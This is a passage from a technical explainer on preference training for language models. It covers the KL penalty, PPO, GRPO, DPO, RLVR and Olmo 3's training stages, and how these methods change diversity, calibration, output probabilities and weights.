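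Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Without the penalty, the policy may find answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with the penalty's weight, β, at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings at 0 and 2. The penalised objective can be solved exactly, and DPO is derived from that solution.

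### PPO's clipping and value network

InstructGPT used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. Ouyang and colleagues generated 512 answers at a time and split them into eight groups of 64, with one update per group. By the second update, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers.

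PPO keeps track of this with a ratio, ρ, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the setting for InstructGPT, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If A is positive, the objective increases with ρ up to 1.2 and is flat after that. If a token's probability started at 0.24, this answer therefore stops raising it once it passes about 0.29. If A is negative, the answer stops lowering the token's probability once ρ falls below 0.8.

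The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose A is −1, but other updates have raised ρ to 1.5. The unclipped value is −1.5 and the clipped value is −1.2. PPO uses −1.5, which still depends on ρ, so the update can lower the token's probability again.

Clipping doesn't put a hard limit on how far a token's probability can move. At the first update ρ is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, and the step in the example above would still take the probability from 0.24 to 0.39. Clipping compares the policy with itself a few updates earlier, so it limits how fast the policy changes, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model over the whole run.

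The reward model scores only complete answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is therefore usually assigned to the last token, while the program applies the KL penalty at each token. To estimate which tokens contributed to the score, PPO trains a value network that predicts how much reward is still to come from a partly written answer.

If the value network's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a token, that token probably helped, and the rise of 0.5 counts towards its advantage. The usual formula, generalised advantage estimation (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026), also includes the changes after later tokens, normally with decreasing weight. The prediction thus serves as a separate baseline for each token.

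Stiennon and colleagues started the value network from a copy of the reward model. They kept its weights separate from the policy's so that updates to the value predictions would not damage the pretrained policy early in training.

### GRPO's group average

PPO for language models uses four networks: the policy and the value network, which are trained, and the reference model and the reward model, which are frozen. The standard estimate is 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one. If each network had 7 billion parameters, the trained ones would need 112 GB each and the frozen ones 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB before activations.

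Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value network and so reduces this to 140 GB. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward becomes the baseline. In the original version, the program also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

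Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Training therefore needs prompts that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

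The drawback of this saving is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake. Over many samples this partly averages out, because correct steps appear more often in successful solutions.

GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping, sometimes with different limits. *WildTrace* (2026) trained an Olmo 3 model using GRPO with groups of eight answers and clipped ρ at 0.8 and 1.272. A higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. GRPO also works with a reward model, although people have mostly used it in RLVR.

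### Replacing the human labeller

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers now often replace some or all of them.

One substitute for human judgements is AI feedback, in which a language model is given two answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and picks the one that fits it better. The reward model then trains on these choices with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The best-known version, Anthropic's constitutional AI from 2022, used AI comparisons for harmlessness but kept human ones for helpfulness. People still decide what counts as good, but by writing principles instead of judging individual answers. The labels inherit any biases the judging model has.

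A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge model checks each item. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for recommending urgent care and one for asking about current medication, and take away two for an invented dose. The total can serve as the reward, without a reward model trained on comparisons. Rubrics suit tasks where experts can name the parts of a good answer but no program can check them.

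*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. The verifier might compare a final number with the known answer, run tests on code, or count whether a response has the requested number of paragraphs. This takes few resources and gives consistent results, but a verifier can reward only what its rules cover, so a correct solution gets the same reward whether the explanation is clear or confusing.

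### Where preference training sits in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of Olmo 3's training, which makes it one of the best-documented recent examples. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with an algorithm built on GRPO.

The SFT stage resembles InstructGPT's in form, but Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000, and took most of the answers from other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For code they kept only answers that passed tests, and for prompts with precise constraints they kept only answers that met them.

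For the DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs of answers using delta learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so that nobody has to compare them. The DPO dataset is also much smaller than the SFT dataset. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copied the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 150,000 pairs after 2.1 million SFT examples.

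The final stage is mostly RLVR, on maths, code and precise instructions, but it also includes general chat, where no simple check exists. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
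| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a judge model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Each stage seems to improve what its signal measures. DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points and slightly lowered the scores for following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised those scores a great deal, but the chat score fell back to its level after SFT. These results come from only one model, and the 7-billion-parameter version's chat score instead rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

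Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements when it came after preference training with DPO than when it came directly after SFT. In the version of Olmo 3 for ordinary conversation, they also used the preference pairs to encourage shorter answers, and the model stayed concise through the later reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training computation than it did for InstructGPT. The extra reinforcement learning steps for Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, roughly a tenth of the GPU time used to train the base model.

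The order of the stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order as Olmo 3 Think, but Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Commercial developers publish much less about their data, so we can't tell from these open recipes how many human comparisons the largest models still depend on.

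## What does RLHF do to the probabilities a base model assigns?

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. This holds whether the reference model is the SFT model or the base model.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the aim is to choose the policy π that maximises

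Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sums run over every possible answer y. The first is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution as follows:

1. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising Σ π(y) [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
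3. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − ln Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

In logarithms, the reward is simply added to the reference model's score:

ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

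Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the products are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68 and 0.05 × e² = 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the third row of the table:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
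| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

With β = 1, the best policy scores 0.56 on the objective. Keeping the reference probabilities would score 0.35. Always giving the third answer would score −1.0, which is a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0.

An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. In a real language model, the softmax function gives every answer a probability above zero, although many are too unlikely ever to appear.

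*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward acts as evidence, and the best policy is the updated distribution. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

The formula applies to whole answers. For a single token, the factor is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might finish the answer after that token. A token therefore gains probability if it tends to lead to answers with higher reward than the alternatives at that position.

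### Why training only approximates it

The derivation assumes that the probability of each answer can change independently. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves the answer to one prompt also affects the answers to others.

The network also learns only from answers it samples. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and scores one point more than every other answer. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy would multiply that answer's odds by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and give it almost every time. But a million samples from the reference model would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

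Training also usually ends before the policy reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian interpretation holds only as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Some RLVR runs have no KL penalty, so all policies that always answer correctly score equally well on the objective. The starting point and the length of the run then determine which of these policies training approaches.

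### DPO

DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training, comes from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β ln Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the policy being trained for π* and obtain the DPO loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

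gap = β ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l) / π_ref(l))

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−gap))]

This is the reward model's loss, with the rewards computed from the policy's own log-probabilities. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the gap becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

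Each update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of β/(1 + exp(gap)). The weight is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy being trained and a frozen reference model. If each has 7 billion parameters, the policy takes 112 GB of memory and the reference model 14 GB by the standard count, for a total of 126 GB, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

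DPO and PPO can produce different models in practice, even though they have the same theoretical optimum. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and its loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the loss would still be 0.31. Both answers would have become less likely, and the lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody had compared. Reinforcement learning would eventually sample and score those answers. The pairs should also be typical of the reference model's output. When they come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred answers.

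### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how post-training changes individual tokens. They had a post-trained model answer a question by choosing its most likely token at each position. For each position, they then gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, and checked where the chosen token ranked among the base model's predictions.

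The base model Llama-2-7B ranked its chat version's top token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Words carrying an answer's facts usually ranked first in both models. The models differed most at the beginning of an answer, which matters for how easily safety training can be undone.

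These figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama-2-Chat was trained with both SFT and RLHF, but Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained only with SFT, had similarly few tokens outside the base model's top three.

They also make the change look smaller than it is. In a 100-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 22 positions, and any of those choices could have changed the rest of the answer. The comparison doesn't capture this because it gives the base model the chat model's preceding tokens at every position. Ranks also don't measure confidence. If a token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99, it may rank first both before and after, but the model's answers will vary much less.

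*Nudging* (2024) found that base and post-trained models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. We would expect this from the formula, because adding a reward term changes the most likely option only if the term exceeds the gap between the two log-probabilities. That gap is about 1 for probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, but more than 5 for 0.99 and 0.005. Its method uses this pattern to steer a base model without training it, by inserting a post-trained model's tokens where the base model is uncertain.

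Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer tokens than SFT does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on reasoning and maths, where rewards usually come from a checker. GRPO moved far fewer tokens out of the base model's top three than SFT did, and many of SFT's changes affected content and presentation as well as reasoning. This makes sense because GRPO, unlike most SFT, trains on the model's own answers.

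### Loss of diversity

RLHF often makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further using PPO against a reward model of human preferences. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no difference.

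Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. The reward model alone doesn't explain this, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries didn't reduce variety across posts on the first two measures.

However, GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries to be better than the SFT model's, for both Reddit posts and news articles. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions, but their diversity measures suit short texts and these models' answers were long.

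Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient β made summaries worse and less varied. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve diversity by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model, so this result suggests that their trained policy was some way from the theoretical optimum.

The direction of the KL divergence may partly explain why networks lose variety. RLHF minimises KL(π‖π*), where π is the policy being trained and π* is the best policy, and this divergence increases only modestly when π leaves out good answers. If π* splits its probability equally between two answers, a policy that always gives the first has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. SFT minimises the divergence in the other direction, which would be infinite for a policy that never gives the second answer.

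More recent work disagrees about which stage of training is responsible:

- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After post-training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all had the same meaning. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many factual questions have one right answer.
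- *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO. It also reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, so loss of diversity isn't inevitable.
- *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and of complete outputs differently, so the answer also depends on what researchers measure.

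Researchers have traced at least one repetitive pattern in a model's writing to particular training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked an open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked models to choose evenly among several options, and over 94% of calls returned the same one. The gap between the top logits sometimes exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Developers can flatten a distribution by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, but with a gap of 14, a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes the problem to instruction training in general, so these results aren't evidence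 about RLHF specifically.

### Typical text and majority tastes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one cause lies in the preference data, because people tend to favour familiar text. They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

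If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the best policy raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.82, 0.16 and 0.01. With β = 0.1, the probability of the first answer becomes 0.999.

The researchers tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating, and they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

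This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much diversity the bias removes. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token and a particular rating scale, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the reward model's own scale. Typical answers may also be clearer, so part of α may reflect real quality.

RLHF could narrow the output even without this bias, by amplifying small majorities. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and 60% of labellers prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their rewards is then 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first answer 60% of the time, which matches the share of labellers who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gives the first answer 98% of the time.

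Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, for example five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. So a post-trained model can still produce many of the less typical answers, although it rarely does when asked for just one.

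### Loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it assigns a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can undo this by shifting too much probability to the most likely answers. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but the match was much worse after post-training.

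The formula helps explain why. Suppose a calibrated model gives the three options of a question probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Over many such questions, each option's average reward equals its probability. If the model can't tell these questions apart, the best policy with β = 0.1 chooses the first option 99.6% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. Always choosing the most likely option is a sensible way to earn reward, but the probabilities no longer show how uncertain the model is. This argument applies to both RLHF and RLVR.

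### Does training create abilities or bring them out?

Post-training may not teach a model anything new if it only reweights answers the base model could already give. The 2023 paper LIMA put forward a version of this view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Lin and colleagues describe it, LIMA produced a good assistant by SFT on only 1,000 examples, and proposed that such training mostly teaches a model which format to use with users.

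Lin and colleagues found support for this in their results for individual tokens, and they also tested it by prompting base models with general instructions and three worked examples in the style of a modern assistant. On 1,000 test prompts, base models using this method, called URIAL, matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) and Llama-2-70B-Chat (SFT and RLHF). That is a stronger result than Ouyang and colleagues got from worked examples with GPT-3, perhaps because of better base models or the style of the examples. It shows that a few examples can replace much of what post-training does for ordinary questions, but not that they can do so for problems the base model almost always gets wrong.

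Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied harder problems using models trained with RLVR, not human preferences. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

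| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

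On a competition maths test, the base model could solve nearly every problem the RLVR model could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RLVR model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

With so many attempts, a model could get maths problems right by guessing, so the researchers read the base model's successful solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. However, the programming and visual reasoning experiments started with models that had already had instruction training, so those results don't compare RLVR with a true base model.

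Reduced randomness explains only part of the effect. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its results slightly, but the base model still did better. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, similar to Kirk and colleagues' result for RLHF. Switching between six reinforcement-learning algorithms made little difference.

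This is strong evidence that the RLVR runs in the study mostly made existing solutions more reliable. That is still valuable, because without a checker nobody knows which of 256 attempts is correct. The result also leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning can go further. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would succeed about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95% would make it succeed 36% of the time. Training would only have reweighted existing steps, but for practical purposes the model would have gained an ability. This is difficult to achieve because training needs successes to reinforce, though these might come from easier problems that share the same steps.

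Longer training may make this possible, a question Yue and colleagues left open. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia paper and the best-known reply, reported that long RLVR runs on a wide range of tasks produced models that solved some problems the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The training also periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In the formula, each replacement multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) again, so an answer once too rare to sample can become common enough to reinforce.

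Another option is to give the model solutions from an outside source. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, raised the base model's success rate at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines this idea with RLVR. Its method selects problems that the model solves rarely or not at all in many attempts, provides guidance from a teacher on those, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Since the new reasoning came from the teacher, this doesn't show that RLVR can discover it alone.

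## What does reinforcement learning change in the weights?

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights much less than SFT does. Studies from 2025 report results that seem to conflict. They found that most weights stay the same but the updates still have almost full rank, and that a single direction in each matrix can nonetheless reproduce nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from RLVR, so it may not carry over to RLHF.

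### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In their ten main models, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The table shows seven of them:

| Method | Training signal | Model | Weights unchanged |
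|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Tulu 3, 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Tulu 3, 70B | 95.2% |
| SimPO (DPO without a reference model) | Preference pairs | Llama 3, 8B | 86.5% |
| KTO | Answers marked good or bad | Eurus, 7B | 96.0% |
| PPO | Automatic scores for steps in maths solutions | Math-Shepherd, 7B | 80.8% |
| GRPO | Maths problems | DeepSeekMath, 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | Automatically checked answers | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

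SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly across all layers and weight matrices. In the four models where the researchers measured rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so training had not by itself produced a low-rank update like a LoRA adapter's.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to training. They trained a model with DPO, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the run with all the others frozen. The second model scored slightly higher on reasoning and maths questions (41.9% on average, compared with 40.3%), and 94.0% of its weights matched the first model's. The frozen weights were bound to match, because they hadn't changed in the first run either, so the test scores are better evidence that training can work without updating them.

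The changes seem to be small mainly because the models trained on text similar to their own output. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%).

### Small updates and 16-bit rounding

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed threshold is unreliable because developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Near 0.0005, a move of about 0.000002 is enough.

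Their own test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after training. In twelve RLVR models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models. The lowest RLVR figures came from two runs of ProRL, the long training recipe from Nvidia. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered their threshold to 10⁻⁸, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in the PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in the KTO model.

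Many of these weights had probably received updates too small to change their stored values. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), in which storing the weights in 32 bits had the same effect without improving performance.

Learning rates may also explain part of the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT. Developers often use lower rates for reinforcement learning, and smaller steps are more likely to be lost to rounding. In one set of experiments described below, the rate was 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and 10⁻⁵ for SFT.

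Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but doesn't cause it. As evidence, they note that the optimiser works in 32 bits and that separate runs from the same model change many of the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

But rounding could also produce this overlap, since the smallest weights cross the threshold most easily in every run. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of the visible changes from RLVR were in the smallest 30% of the weights. By their figures, about two thirds of these small weights changed visibly, compared with about a tenth of the others.

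### Does RLVR avoid the main singular directions?

Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR changes a weight matrix mostly outside its principal directions, the singular directions with the largest singular values, and that SFT changes those directions much more.

Shen and colleagues applied the same measurements to Qwen3-8B. They included on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model provides guidance on every token:

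| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the principal directions in one layer | over 10° | about 1° | under 0.5° |
| Relative change in the singular values | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Visible changes in the smallest 30% of weights | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

SFT started from the base model here, while the other two methods started from the SFT model, so the starting point might explain some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison between two models that were each trained from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar maths performance, and they found the same pattern. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RLVR left 68.3% unchanged and caused much less rotation.

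It's less clear that RLVR specifically avoids the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues' theory starts from the idea that each reinforcement-learning step changes the policy only slightly, which limits the size of the weight update. A standard result in linear algebra then limits how far the top k singular directions can rotate:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and σ_k and σ_{k+1} are neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. If σ_k and σ_{k+1} differ by 1, an update of size 0.01 can rotate the directions by at most about 0.6°, and one of size 0.2 by at most about 12°. This limit holds for small updates in any direction, so little rotation may simply mean that RLVR makes small updates.

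Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values and called the largest entries in the result "principal weights". RLVR visibly changed fewer of these than expected by chance. However, principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights.

In another experiment, the researchers rotated the matrices in certain layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap between runs in those layers then fell to chance. They interpret this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are small, so rounding alone could explain the result.

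Their training experiments are more persuasive. When RLVR could change only the half of the weights they classed as principal, the policy moved away from the base model slowly and performed worse. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed an ordinary run. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that trains the largest components of a matrix, also gave no clear benefit in RLVR and often collapsed at high learning rates.

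These results show that RLVR can work well without changing the principal weights. They don't fully rule out rounding as an explanation, because an update that rounding removes has no effect on a model that computes with 16-bit weights.

### Full rank and a dominant direction

An update can have full rank and still be concentrated in one direction, because rank counts every direction with a non-zero singular value, however small. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 update has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01. Its rank is 4,096, the maximum. Its total squared size is 10² + 4,095 × 0.01² ≈ 100.41, and the first direction accounts for 99.6% of that.

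Mukherjee and colleagues' finding of nearly full rank is therefore compatible, in principle, with a very simple update. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for such an update in models trained mostly by RLVR on maths. They took the SVD of each matrix's ΔW, kept only the largest component, scaled it up and added it to the base model. On average, the models with these rank-1 updates reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

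This is a share of total accuracy, so the share of the improvement is somewhat lower. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-1 model scoring 79.2% would have 99% of the final accuracy and 96% of the gain. Recovering that much with one direction per matrix would still be remarkable.

The direction also seems to settle early. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of a run to predict the final rank-1 update. For Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, the predicted model averaged 53.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model. The gap was larger with GRPO, where the predicted model averaged 49.4% and the fully trained model 51.5%.

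Much of the benefit may come from how the model begins its answer. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of a rank-1 model's solution and let it continue, it was nearly as accurate as the fully trained model. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that post-training changes the beginning of an answer most.

### What the rescaling implies

Real updates are much less concentrated than the example with singular values of 10 and 0.01. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO model, the largest piece had on average 19.3% of the update's size, or about 3.7% of its squared size. If the largest singular value were 10, as in the example, the other 4,095 would be about 0.8 each.

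Before adding the rank-1 piece to the base model, Cai and colleagues multiplied it by

α = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW⁽¹⁾‖

where each size is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ΔW⁽¹⁾ is the largest piece. This gives the piece the same size as the whole update. With a share of 19.3%, it makes the piece about five times as strong as it was in the trained model. Accuracy peaked at around 0.7 times this strength, or about 3.6 times the original.

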